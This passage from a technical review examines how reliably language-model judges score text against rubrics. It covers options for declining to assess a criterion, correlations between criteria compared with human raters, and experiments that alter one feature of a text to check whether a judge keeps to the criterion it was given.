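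This also explains why requiring evidence did little in one test. Brown and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 cite a specific observation for each requirement and mark any requirement without one as unverified. The false note still overturned 16% of correct verdicts, down from 18%. Most of the judges that changed their verdicts already had the observations they needed. A one-line warning not to defer to earlier reviews reduced the share to 5%, but the judge then also ignored many notes that would have corrected its mistakes.

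### An explicit "cannot assess"

*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes open-source software that builds the option to decline into the rubric. For a yes-or-no criterion, the judge returns MET, UNMET or CANNOT_ASSESS, with a one- or two-sentence explanation that cites evidence. *PReMISE*'s check for missing material happens before scoring and applies to the whole rubric. CANNOT_ASSESS also covers cases where the rubric is sound in general but the judge can't apply it to a particular text.

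The software then has to turn the verdicts into a score. In the simplest case, where every criterion has a positive weight, the formula is

score = Σ vᵢwᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where wᵢ is the weight of criterion i and vᵢ is 1 if the text meets it and 0 if not. There are four settings for a criterion that the judge couldn't assess, called SKIP, ZERO, PARTIAL and FAIL. SKIP removes the criterion from both sums. The other settings keep it and give it a value.

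The score depends heavily on how the software treats a criterion the judge could not assess. Suppose a rubric gives equal weight to grammatical sentences and agreement with the article, and the judge receives the manhole summary without the article. It marks the first criterion as met and the second as impossible to assess. If the software skips the second, the summary scores 1/1, or 100%, even though it misreports the incident. If the software counts the second as zero, the score is 1/2, and an accurate, grammatical summary would also get 50% if the article were missing. Half credit gives 75%, which is no better justified. Users can't tell from any of these scores that the judge declined to assess a criterion, so they need to see the list of unassessed criteria next to the score.

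It is less clear whether letting the judge decline to score a criterion makes its scores more accurate. Rao and Callison-Burch used three models to judge 80 chatbot conversations, varying the order of the answer options, the use of examples and the number of judges. The full default setup, which skips unassessed criteria, agreed with the reference labels slightly more often than a stripped-down version, by 3.1, 2.7 and 0.2 percentage points for the three models. But the stripped-down version changed several things at once and each configuration ran only once, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of letting the judge decline.

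### Whether the option invites evasion

One objection is that a judge allowed to decline will do so whenever a question is difficult. Xu's data partly support this. On the 100 claims with one-sided evidence, where the judge should take a side, the older panel was right 95% of the time when it could choose between "supports", "refutes" and "not enough information". With the four-verdict prompt, accuracy fell to 78%, and the panel called the evidence conflicting in 17 of the 100 cases.

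But the first of those figures also counts against the objection. The panel could already decline in the three-verdict version, and it did so wrongly in at most five cases out of 100. The problem arose with a prompt that told the judge to prefer "conflicting" and gave examples only of that verdict. It is unclear how much of the problem is due to the wording, because Xu reports in one place that false "conflicting" verdicts were rarer under the neutral prompt than under the strong one, and reports the opposite in another.

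Attempts to make judges more cautious can also replace one kind of error with another. When GPT-5.6 Terra first had to list the evidence on each side, it gave 17 fewer one-sided verdicts on mixed evidence, but it also called one-sided evidence conflicting in 11 more cases. Much of the apparent improvement came from a general shift towards answering "conflicting". Greater caution doesn't always have this effect, since the same procedure removed 14 one-sided verdicts for gpt-oss-120b without causing any more false reports of conflict. The rate at which a judge declines questions means little unless it is compared with how often the judge declines when the evidence is complete.

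The harm from declining also depends on how much the judge declines to evaluate. A judge without the article can still assess a summary's grammar, so refusing to evaluate the summary at all is evasive. If it assesses the grammar and declines only to comment on accuracy, it has answered everything it could. If it also has to name the missing material, the user can easily catch a false excuse by checking whether the article was in the prompt.

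## Correlation studies: whether scores on different criteria move together

A judge that has all the evidence it needs can still let one feature affect its score for another. A single score rarely reveals this, so a researcher can have the judge rate a few hundred texts on several criteria and calculate the correlation between the scores for each pair. If the fluency scores follow the consistency scores almost exactly, the judge may be rating the same thing both times.

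But fluent summaries may also tend to be accurate, so researchers need a standard of comparison, usually human ratings of the same texts on the same criteria. SummEval has such ratings, from experts and crowd workers, for 16 systems' summaries of 100 news articles.

### How closely the human ratings go together

Dai, Karimi and Fang (2024), in *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics*, calculated these correlations for SummEval's human raters. For each criterion, they ranked the 16 systems by their average scores over the articles, then compared the rankings using Kendall's tau. Tau is the share of the 120 possible pairs of systems that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders.

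| Pair of criteria | Experts | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency and relevance | 0.745 | 0.326 |
| Coherence and relevance | 0.700 | 0.393 |
| Fluency and consistency | 0.594 | 0.343 |
| Coherence and fluency | 0.544 | 0.500 |
| Consistency and relevance | 0.500 | 0.168 |
| Coherence and consistency | 0.300 | 0.310 |

If there are no ties, a tau of 0.745 means that the experts' fluency and relevance rankings agree on about 87% of the pairs. Even the lowest expert figure, 0.300, means agreement on 65%. So a judge whose fluency and relevance rankings correlated at 0.7 would appear to confuse the two criteria no more than the experts do.

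The crowd workers' correlations are lower for five of the six pairs, but the workers probably didn't separate the criteria better than the experts did. Their rankings of the systems barely agreed with the experts' on any criterion (the correlations lay between −0.159 and 0.142), and scores given more or less at random don't correlate with one another. Low correlations between criteria are therefore a good sign only if the scores also agree with some independent measure of each criterion.

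### GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Prometheus on SummEval

This concern about language models goes back at least to a preliminary study by Hu and colleagues. They asked GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to rate SummEval's summaries on the four criteria. The model wrote an analysis before each rating, and they averaged 20 answers to get each score. They used Pearson correlation, which measures how close the relation between two sets of scores is to a straight line, so their results can't be compared directly with the figures in the table above.

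Hu and colleagues noticed that most of the correlations between GPT-3.5's scores on different criteria were significantly higher than the corresponding correlations between human ratings. The model's scores on one criterion could also agree better with human ratings of a different criterion than with human ratings of the same criterion, for example with fluency and relevance. The researchers suspected that the model was confusing the criteria, and tested this by adding one type of flaw at a time to summaries and other texts.

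They also ran the preliminary study with GPT-4 and with Prometheus, a smaller model trained specifically to evaluate text. The table shows how well each judge's scores correlated with human ratings of the same criterion.

| Judge | Fluency | Coherence | Relevance | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| Prometheus | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.34 |

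GPT-4 agreed with the human raters much better than GPT-3.5 did on three of the four criteria, but Hu and colleagues thought that it confused the criteria with one another, if anything, more severely. A developer who chose a judge by its agreement with people would have picked GPT-4 and might never have noticed this confusion.

There is a less damaging explanation for part of this. Random error in ratings weakens any correlation between them, by an amount that depends on reliability, the share of the variation in the ratings that isn't random:

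observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

Suppose, to use invented figures, that the true correlation between two qualities in a set of summaries is 0.7. Human ratings with a reliability of 0.6 on both qualities would correlate at only 0.42. A judge's scores with a reliability of 0.95 would correlate at about 0.67, even if the judge never confused the two qualities. Averaging 20 answers removes much of the random variation in a model's scores, so some of the gap between GPT-3.5 and the human raters may come from this. It's hard to say how much without knowing the reliability of both sets of scores.

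Random error could also contribute to the other result. If the human fluency ratings are noisier than the human relevance ratings, any sensible score will correlate less with the fluency ratings. GPT-3.5 did agree least with people on fluency. Still, when a judge's scores agree better with human ratings of a different criterion than with ratings of the one it was asked to evaluate, users have little reason to trust that the scores measure the requested criterion.

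### Removing the overlap between two criteria

The same difficulty affects older scoring programs. Ernst, Shapira and colleagues (2023), in *Re-Examining Summarization Evaluation across Multiple Quality Criteria*, found that the programs considered best at measuring certain criteria failed to detect even drastic damage to a summary on those criteria. Some of the high correlations behind that reputation were spurious. A program's scores can correlate with human relevance ratings even if it actually measures something else that usually accompanies relevance.

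One way to look for this in a judge is a partial correlation, which estimates how strongly two sets of scores would correlate if a third were held constant. Take a judge's fluency scores (J), human ratings of factual accuracy (A) and human ratings of fluency (F). The partial correlation between the judge's scores and accuracy, with fluency held constant, is

r(JA·F) = (r(JA) − r(JF) × r(AF)) / √((1 − r(JF)²) × (1 − r(AF)²))

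Suppose, with invented figures, that the judge's fluency scores correlate 0.5 with human accuracy ratings but only 0.4 with human fluency ratings, and that the two human ratings correlate 0.3 with each other. The result is

(0.5 − 0.4 × 0.3) / √(0.84 × 0.91) = 0.38 / 0.874 ≈ 0.43

The overlap between fluency and accuracy in the human ratings therefore explains only a little of the correlation, which falls from 0.5 to 0.43. Among summaries that people consider equally fluent, this judge still tends to give higher fluency scores to the more accurate ones. If the overlap explained the whole correlation, the original figure would have been 0.4 × 0.3, or 0.12.

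In the reverse calculation, with accuracy held constant, the judge's fluency scores still correlate about 0.30 with human fluency scores. The judge seems to respond to both fluency and accuracy, which fits an off-criterion score shift better than outright criterion substitution. A partial correlation near zero would have pointed to substitution.

The formula treats the human fluency ratings as a perfect measure of fluency, which they aren't. If half of the variation in those ratings were random error, correcting for it would lower the 0.43 to about 0.35. The formula also doesn't control for features that nobody rated. For example, longer summaries might get higher accuracy ratings from people and higher fluency scores from the judge, in which case an effect of length would appear in the partial correlation as an effect of accuracy.

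### Whether the overall verdict follows the rubric

Many rubrics ask the judge for an overall verdict as well as a score on each criterion. Researchers can then check how well the judge's criterion scores explain its verdict. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) call this schematic adherence in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*.

Feuer and colleagues measured this on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions from users of the website Chatbot Arena. For each question, the judge compares a model's answer with a baseline model's answer. The judge first compared the two on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and was instructed not to mix these criteria. It then considered how much each criterion should count for that kind of question and chose one of five verdicts, ranging from a clear win for one answer, through a tie, to a clear win for the other. Feuer and colleagues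 converted the five comparisons and the verdict to a scale from 1 to 5.

They then fitted a formula that predicts the overall score o from the five criterion scores f₁ to f₅:

o = β₀ + β₁f₁ + β₂f₂ + … + β₅f₅ + ε

Each β is the weight of a criterion, which the fitting procedure estimates from the data, and ε is whatever the criteria fail to predict. A second version adds squares and products of the scores, in case the judge combined them in a more complicated way. The measure is R², the share of the variation in the overall scores that the formula explains:

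R² = 1 − Σ(o − ô)² / Σ(o − ō)²

where ô is the predicted score and ō the average. Feuer and colleagues use whichever version of the formula gives the higher R².

| Judge | Explained by the simple formula | Explained by the better formula | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.3% | 73.8% | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 51.8% | 55.4% | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 45.9% | 48.1% | 51.9% |
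| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 36.9–37.6% | 39.4–40.0% | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 26.0% | 29.2% | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 6.8–10.1% | 9.5–12.6% | 87.4–90.5% |

Working through the problem in writing before answering ("reasoning") helped both models that could do it, but DeepSeek-R1-32B's criterion scores still explained less than a third of its verdicts. All four judge models are now old, and the results come from one benchmark and one rubric.

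Feuer and colleagues interpret the unexplained share as a failure to follow the rubric. It is better read as an upper limit on how much the judges relied on features outside the rubric. Some of it probably does reflect such features, since a judge that preferred longer answers regardless of merit would produce this pattern. But the instructions told the judge to reconsider the weights for each kind of question. A sensible judge might give correctness most of the weight in a mathematics problem and style most of it in a poem, and a formula with one set of weights for all 500 questions would fit such a judge badly. The unexplained share also includes random variation in the verdicts. And when the software couldn't find a verdict in the judge's reply, it recorded a tie, which may have had nothing to do with the criterion scores.

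High schematic adherence doesn't prove that a judge keeps to each criterion either. If a judge simply preferred one answer and declared it the winner on all five criteria and overall, its criterion scores would predict its verdict perfectly, for an R² of 1, even though it never considered the criteria separately. So GPT-4o-mini's lead in the table doesn't show that its safety scores were based on safety.

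Averaged over the four judges, the correlations between criteria exceeded 0.93 for most pairs. Feuer and colleagues conclude that the judges couldn't meaningfully separate the criteria. They had no human ratings on the five criteria for comparison, and some correlation would be expected because strong models tend to give answers that are better in several ways. But completeness and conciseness often conflict, so all five are unlikely to be this closely correlated in the answers themselves. The judges also gave all six scores in one reply, and *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) reports that earlier scores in a reply can influence later ones.

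This does not appear in Arena-Hard Auto's published rankings. The benchmark converts the verdicts into wins and losses, then calculates ratings with a method similar to chess's Elo system. The criteria explained at least 99.8% of the variation in the resulting overall ratings. Feuer and colleagues blame the method, which forces the models into a single order even if the judge preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Combining hundreds of verdicts would also cancel out much of the random error. Correlations between rankings of systems can be much higher than correlations between scores for individual texts, so the correlations for SummEval's human raters call for the same caution. Dai and colleagues averaged each system's scores over 100 articles before calculating them.

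An earlier paper by Feuer and other colleagues, *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), argued that judges in this kind of benchmark respond more to style than to substance. The later study, which tried to measure how far verdicts depart from the rubric as a whole, based its rubric partly on the earlier paper.

### Correlated criteria without a confused judge

A criterion can be useful even when its scores correlate with scores on other criteria. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) examined scores on five criteria for 210 attempts at consulting tasks by AI agents. The correlations ranged from 0.45 to 0.74, and the rubric was probably measuring two or three underlying qualities rather than five. Even so, each criterion contributed separately to the decision whether to accept the work. Scores on two criteria can be similar for most texts but differ for a text where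 the difference matters, as fluency and consistency scores do for the manhole summary.

Human raters show halo effects too, so high correlations between a model's scores on different criteria are a reason to prefer human raters only if the correlations between human scores are lower. Sunkavalli tested this with essays, and the result depended on the method. The main data were 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam, each scored by 12 language models on five competencies. The raw correlations between competencies ranged from 0.48 to 0.79 for the models and averaged 0.64 for the human scores. To measure halo more directly, Sunkavalli used a statistical model to remove the effects of essay quality and of how harshly each rater marked, then correlated what remained. The remaining correlations averaged 0.26 for the language models, ranging from 0.15 for Claude Sonnet 4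 and 4.5 to 0.49 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite.

Sunkavalli compared these figures with those of trained human raters who had scored two sets of English essays. The humans' figures were 0.07 or less on one set and 0.26 on the other, so the language models appeared to show at least as much halo as people. He then had the models score the same English essays on the same traits and repeated the calculation for models and humans together. This time the models generally showed less halo than the humans. Their median was 0.19 on one set, against 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters, and 0.37 on the other, against 0.53 and 0.59. No model showed more halo than the human rater with the higher figure on either set.

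The human scores were the same in both comparisons, but their halo figures roughly doubled or more because the second calculation included the language models. Sunkavalli added the second comparison after seeing the result of the first, and considers the question open. At the very least, halo figures can't be compared between studies that used different texts or calculations, which makes the studies above harder to interpret. Hu and colleagues compared models and people on the same summaries, which is the right design, but they used raw correlations. Feuer and colleagues had no human figures.

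### When the texts are too much alike

The choice of texts can change a coefficient even if the judge stays the same. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) shows this for reliability statistics, which measure how consistently a set of scores ranks texts. Feuer and colleagues used one of these statistics, Cronbach's alpha, in a second measure of how well a benchmark's criteria work.

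Zhu wrote 210 short answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten points that the answer might or might not contain. Because he had constructed the answers, he knew the right verdict on every point. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the answers, giving usable verdicts for 180 of them with an error rate of 4.72%. Zhu then calculated KR-20, the version of Cronbach's alpha for yes-or-no items. It was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones. A judge that made no mistakes would therefore have had almost the same KR-20, so the 0.52 can't be read as a measure of the judge's quality.

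A simplified formula shows where the number comes from:

Kρ / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

K is the number of checklist points and ρ is the average correlation between them. With ten points and the average correlation of 0.098 found in the correct verdicts, the formula gives 0.52. The average correlation depends on how much the answers differ in overall quality. The points rise and fall together if some answers contain nearly all of their points and others hardly any, but not if every answer contains about half of its points.

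In a simulation, Zhu kept the error rate at 4.72% and changed only how much the answers differed in quality. KR-20 rose from 0.01 when the answers were similar in quality to 0.68 when they differed widely. A judge with a 10% error rate scored 0.451 on one set of answers, and a judge with a 20% error rate scored 0.457 on a more varied set. Psychologists call this problem range restriction. Zhu acknowledges that Feuer and colleagues avoided part of it by testing all their judges on the same benchmark. He adds that alpha still doesn't necessarily rank judges by accuracy, because repeating the same kind of error within an answer can raise a judge's alpha.

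Zhu tested only reliability coefficients, but range restriction affects correlations between criteria in much the same way. If all the summaries in a collection are well written, their fluency scores will differ mostly by chance and will barely correlate with scores on other criteria. Adding a few dozen garbled summaries that are bad in every respect would raise the correlations for almost any judge, including a perfect one. SummEval's summaries come from systems built by 2020. Dai and colleagues observe that more recent models write well but still get facts wrong. A new collection of summaries from these models might therefore show a low correlation between fluency and consistency even for a judge that often confuses the two.

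## Experiments that change one feature of the text

When a judge gives its highest fluency scores to the most accurate summaries, an experiment can test whether the accuracy raised the scores, which a correlation can't show. A researcher takes a good summary and makes a copy with one false statement, keeping the grammar, length and sentence order the same. The judge scores each version on one named criterion without seeing the other, and the researcher compares the scores. The false statement should lower the score if the criterion is accuracy but not if it is fluency. A drop in the fluency score is an off-criterion score shift.

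A sensitivity test checks that the score changes when the named feature changes, and an invariance test checks that the score stays the same when only other features change. Passing the invariance test is weak evidence on its own, because a judge that misses a false statement added to the text will give the same fluency score whether or not it keeps to the criterion.

Because each text serves as its own comparison, researchers don't have to estimate how closely fluency and accuracy go together in ordinary writing. But they must decide which scores each change should affect and make sure that the change alters only the intended feature.

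### A thousand texts and 18 kinds of damage

Hu and colleagues ran such an experiment in early 2024 because GPT-3.5's scores on different criteria were highly correlated. They used 1,000 short texts: 200 news summaries, 200 summaries of dialogues, 300 paraphrases and 300 descriptions of data tables. People had written the dialogue summaries. GPT-4 wrote or improved the rest because the reference texts in the existing datasets were often poor. GPT-3.5 scored the originals at around 5 on every criterion, on a scale from 1 to 5, so scores could fall by up to four points.

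Each text was then damaged in 18 ways, one at a time, which produced 18,000 damaged versions. In one original, Josh wants to buy a tablet, Brian prefers other brands to Apple, and Josh will call Brian after work. In the version with conflicting facts, Brian calls Apple the best brand and advises Josh against buying Samsung. Another version puts the phone call first, another omits it, and another contains misspellings such as "wantts" and "kno". Simple rules produced four of the 18 kinds of damage, including the misspellings and the deleted sentences. GPT-4 produced the other 14, following ten handwritten examples of each.

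The judge scored the texts on 11 criteria, which Hu and colleagues arranged as a tree. Overall quality, at the top, divides into readability and adequacy. Readability covers coherence, simplicity and fluency, and fluency includes grammaticality. Adequacy covers informativeness and faithfulness to the source. Faithfulness divides into non-contradiction (nothing conflicts with the source) and non-hallucination (nothing goes beyond what the source can confirm or refute).

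Damage to one criterion should lower the score on that criterion and on every broader one that contains it. A misspelling should therefore lower grammaticality, fluency, readability and overall quality, but not coherence or faithfulness. For each kind of damage j, Hu and colleagues call the criteria that should respond C_T and the rest C_F. They measure the response as the average fall in the score:

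sᵢⱼ = (1/N) Σₖ [M(xₖ, vₖ, cᵢ) − M(pⱼ(xₖ), vₖ, cᵢ)]

M is the judge's score, xₖ is an original text, and pⱼ(xₖ) is the same text after damage of kind j. cᵢ is the criterion, vₖ is everything else in the prompt, such as the task instructions and the source, and N is the number of texts. If a kind of damage lowered the scores of half the texts by two points and left the other scores unchanged, s would be 1. It should be clearly above zero for criteria in C_T and zero for criteria in C_F.

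The 40 annotators mentioned earlier checked this division. They compared an original with its damaged version and said which was better on a given criterion, that the two were equal, or that they were uncertain. When they used the detailed definitions, the majority agreed with the researchers on 187 of the 198 combinations of damage and criterion. Hu and colleagues left the other 11 out of both sets. For instance, the annotators also counted a statement contradicting the source as a hallucination, while the researchers had defined hallucination more narrowly.

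### How GPT-3.5's scores moved

The table gives the average fall for eight of the 18 kinds of damage. GPT-3.5 wrote a short analysis before each rating, and each score is an average of ten ratings.

| Damage | Criterion it targets | Fall on that criterion | Fall on grammaticality | Fall on coherence | Fall on non-contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | Grammaticality | 3.65 | 3.65 | 1.16 | 1.22 |
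| Repeated content | Fluency | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Uncommon phrases | Simplicity | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Sentences in the wrong order | Coherence | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| A deleted sentence | Informativeness | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Added details not in the source | Non-hallucination | 2.17 | 0.41 | 0.22 | 1.18 |
| Conflicting facts | Non-contradiction | 3.68 | 2.78 | 2.91 | 3.68 |
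| A negated statement | Non-contradiction | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.61 |

Conflicting facts caused the largest off-criterion shifts, lowering the scores GPT-3.5 gave for grammaticality by 2.78 points and for fluency by 2.80. Incorrect verb forms, which are grammatical errors, lowered grammaticality by only slightly more, 2.97 points, although the definition in the prompt included the instruction to judge grammar "regardless of its content and meaning". The requested criterion still made some difference, since conflicting facts lowered the non-contradiction score by 3.68. This fits a very large off-criterion score shift better than complete criterion substitution.

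Spelling mistakes affected the scores less evenly, lowering grammaticality by 3.65 points, coherence by 1.16 and faithfulness by 0.69. Hu and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5 could not easily disregard grammatical errors but still distinguished to some extent which criteria they belonged to. It separated the criteria better when details were added, which lowered non-hallucination by more than two points but fluency by only 0.27.

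In the sensitivity test, GPT-3.5 lowered informativeness by only 0.11 when a sentence was missing. It lowered coherence by only 0.15 when the sentences were in the wrong order and by 0.05 when connectives such as "therefore" were misused, but by 2.91 when facts conflicted. Anyone who used these coherence scores to find badly organised summaries would mostly have found inaccurate ones.

It is harder to say how far the informativeness and coherence scores should have fallen, because the annotators judged which text was worse but not by how many points, and Josh's summary is missing only the sentence about the phone call. An average fall of 0.11 could also mean that one summary in nine lost a full point and the others lost nothing. The finding about repetition is weaker still, because the annotators also tended to overlook repeated content when they judged fluency, although the definition mentioned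 it.

The negation row shows why an invariance result needs a sensitivity result beside it. Adding "not" to the statement that Josh will call Brian lowered the grammaticality score by only 0.22, a small drop next to 2.78, but it also lowered the non-contradiction score by only 0.61. GPT-3.5 had apparently missed many of the negations, so the small change in grammaticality doesn't by itself show that it kept to the criterion.

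### GPT-4, Prometheus and longer definitions

Hu and colleagues tested GPT-4 on a fifth of the data because it was expensive in early 2024. It detected more of the damage than GPT-3.5 did. Every kind of damage should lower the score for overall quality. Negating a statement lowered it by 1.93 points with GPT-4 and 0.31 with GPT-3.5, and deleting a sentence lowered it by 0.77 and 0.10. Yet GPT-4 did worse on the invariance test, where grammatical errors and contradictions again caused the most problems. Both results could have the same cause, since a model that detects more flaws has more opportunities to count them against the wrong criterion. Prometheus did worst on both tests and hardly distinguished the criteria.

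Hu and colleagues wrote five descriptions of each criterion, from the bare term to a full list of what earns each score from 1 to 5. GPT-3.5 behaved almost identically with all of them. More detail made the falls in C_T somewhat larger and the scores on different criteria a little less alike, but the unwanted shifts in C_F varied without a clear pattern. The detail helped the annotators much more, raising their agreement with the researchers' expectations from 76.8% with the bare terms to 94.4%. Hu and colleagues think that GPT-3.5 relied mainly on the name of the criterion and what it had learned about that name in training. The definitions mattered more for unusual names, such as "non-hallucination".

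The scores stayed sensitive to grammar and contradictions even when the prompt left the criterion blank. Hu and colleagues infer that the model has a default way of evaluating text, which it applies on top of whatever criterion it receives. They also tried several remedies:

- telling the judge to rely only on the given criterion, which produced slight and unstable improvements
- having it list the problems relevant to the criterion before it rated the text
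- having it check whether its evaluation had kept to the criterion, then revise it
- adding the definitions of the other criteria to the prompt

Each helped to some degree, but none had a generally significant effect.

### Tests of newer models

All of these results come from models released in 2023. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) still cites the experiment, but no known study has replicated its full design with models from 2025 or 2026. Audits of recent judges tend to work from scores alone. Sunkavalli, for example, didn't edit the essays, so his halo figures can't show which feature of an essay affected which score.

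The closest later study is *Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review* (2025). Li, Li and colleagues took 508 papers accepted at ICLR 2024, a machine learning conference, and damaged them in three ways. They exaggerated the contribution's novelty, removed essential details of the method to weaken soundness, or added typing errors and disorder to spoil the presentation. GPT-4o reviewed the original and damaged papers, scoring contribution, soundness and presentation from 1 to 4 and the whole paper from 1 to 10.

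The scores hardly changed. The average score on each of the three criteria changed by at most 0.03 points, and the overall rating fell by at most 0.07. The only statistically significant change was in GPT-4o's presentation score, which fell when the details of the method were missing, while its soundness score stayed the same. Li and colleagues interpret this as the model confusing the criteria and treating a gap in the science as a problem with the writing.

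That interpretation relies heavily on a change that rounds to 0.00 points. A paper that omits how its method works is also harder to follow, so a slightly lower presentation score could be reasonable. The unchanged soundness score is better evidence of a problem, though a long paper may repeat some of the removed content elsewhere. The study also counts GPT-4o as passing the invariance test when typing errors didn't change its contribution and soundness scores. But the errors didn't significantly lower the presentation score either, so GPT-4o may not have responded to them. Because GPT-4o gave all its scores in one review, the study doesn't isolate single criteria as cleanly as the 2024 experiment did.

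### Stability and responsiveness

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* has more recent judges and better edits, but only one criterion. Chen and colleagues asked seven models whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence allows. They measured two probabilities for each judge:

S = Pr[J(x) = J(Tx)], for edits T that should leave the verdict alone

R = Pr[J(x) ≠ J(Tx)], for edits T that should change it

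J(x) is the judge's verdict on the original claim and J(Tx) its verdict on the edited one. S measures stability, and 1 − S is how often a harmless edit changes the verdict. R measures responsiveness. Chen and colleagues do not combine the two numbers, because a judge that always gives the same verdict (S = 1, R = 0) and one that changes its verdict after any edit (S = 0, R = 1) would both average 0.5.

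The harmless edits changed the formatting, made the wording more formal or reordered the clauses. The others made the claim go beyond the evidence, either by widening its scope or by stating it more strongly. For example, if the evidence supports the claim that a method may improve performance in one river basin, writing "in all basins" widens the scope. Dropping "may", or writing that the method "substantially and consistently" improves performance, states the claim more strongly.

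Judges differ in how readily they change a verdict, so comparing their R directly would be unfair. Chen and colleagues therefore asked the judges for graded scores and converted these into verdicts themselves, using a cut-off for each judge that kept S at 0.90 or higher.

| Judge | S | R | R, wider claims | R, stronger claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 | 0.629 | 0.500 |
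| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.906 | 0.447 | 0.474 | 0.423 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 | 0.474 | 0.349 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.958 | 0.309 | 0.405 | 0.223 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 | 0.362 | 0.140 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 | 0.239 | 0.107 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 | 0.095 | 0.092 |
| Average | 0.945 | 0.319 | 0.383 | 0.262 |

On average, the verdict stayed the same after 94.5% of the harmless edits (S) but changed after only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it (R). S is high partly because the researchers chose cut-offs that guaranteed at least 0.90, so the main finding is how low R is at that level of stability. The judges did respond to the criterion, since harmless edits changed the verdict only 5.5% of the time, far less often than the edits that should have changed it. But even Claude Haiku 4.5 missed more than two in five of the overreaching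 claims, and Llama 4 Scout missed nine in ten.

Every judge detected wider claims more often than stronger ones, although the gap was negligible for Llama 4 Scout. Widening a claim by changing its quantifier, such as from "some" to "all", altered the verdict 44.5% of the time, while strengthening it by removing a hedge such as "may" altered the verdict 21.0% of the time. If a user asks one of these judges to find overconfident sentences, it will probably miss most of those whose only fault is a missing hedge.

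These results neither confirm nor overturn the ones for GPT-3.5, because Chen and colleagues never tested whether inserting a false fact or a misspelling changed the verdict on overreach. Their harmless edits are mild, and a judge could ignore bold type but still lower its score for an error unrelated to the criterion. Their subtle edits are also a harder test of sensitivity than a summary that recommends the wrong brand of tablet.

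Another reason for caution is that the judges are mostly small or inexpensive models, so the averages may not apply to the strongest ones. Some judges were also inconsistent. When Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the same sentence again at a temperature of 0, it repeated its grade only 41% of the time. The paper reports results from four domains without naming them. Its abstract also says that wider and stronger claims respond in opposite directions when a model is told to be accurate, but the section on that experiment says the researchers didn't measure this.

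### Edits that change more than one feature

All of these experiments depend on each edit changing only one feature, which edits rarely do. The details that Hu and colleagues added to test for hallucination also made sentences longer, which may explain why the simplicity score fell by 1.10 points. A misspelled name can leave a reader unsure who did what, so misspellings could justify a somewhat lower faithfulness score. Changing one fact in a summary may make it conflict with the next sentence and so reduce coherence. If so, part of the 2.91-point fall in coherence was justified.

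The objection is weaker for grammar. Recommending Apple instead of Samsung could hardly make a sentence ungrammatical, and the annotators agreed that conflicting facts shouldn't affect grammaticality or fluency. The drops of 2.78 and 2.80 points are therefore the experiment's strongest evidence that a judge scored something other than its criterion.

But the annotators checked only 72 of the 18,000 damaged texts, covering the 18 kinds of damage on four original texts, one from each dataset. Hu and colleagues also inspected a sample of the edits. *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (2024) used a similar procedure, both for edits meant to lower a score and for edits meant to leave it unchanged. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the edits, and the researchers reviewed a quarter of them in each category while they refined its instructions. Checking a sample can show that a kind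 of damage usually works as intended, but some faulty edits will remain.

An edit can also have unchecked side effects. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o act as a meta-reviewer, which reads the paper, its reviews and the authors' reply before giving an overall score. Damaged papers scored higher than the originals. With a prompt that asked only for a score, the gain was 0.34 points for exaggerated novelty, 0.36 for missing details and 0.32 for typing errors. Three such different kinds of damage are unlikely to produce nearly the same gain by themselves. The damaged papers may have shared something else, perhaps a trace of the rewriting, since GPT-4o also made the edits. Scoring papers that GPT-4o had rewritten without damaging them would show whether the rewriting alone raised the score.

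Chen and colleagues took more precautions, using models from separate families to write, check and judge the edits. Three people then labelled whether either sentence in each of the 478 pairs claimed more than the evidence allowed, without knowing which sentence was the original. Pairwise agreement among the three was 85%. The researchers kept an edit only if the majority label matched its purpose, which left 246 of the 288 overreaching edits and 96 of the 190 harmless ones.

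Chen and colleagues found the harmless edits the hardest to make. They had planned to lengthen some sentences without changing their meaning, but the model that wrote the edits kept adding phrases such as "as is well known", which make a claim of their own. In an early batch of 46 edits, the annotators thought that 67.4% changed how much the sentence claimed. Rewording the instructions three times didn't help, but a program that rejected a fixed list of such phrases reduced the figure to 10.9%.

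The annotators still disagreed after that, and filtering could not resolve it. One of them thought that adding a description to a noun, as in "aerosols, the artificially designed particles", makes the sentence claim more, but the other two almost never did. Chen and colleagues dropped both kinds of lengthening edit, so their S doesn't cover length, one of the features that earlier research had most often found to bias judges.

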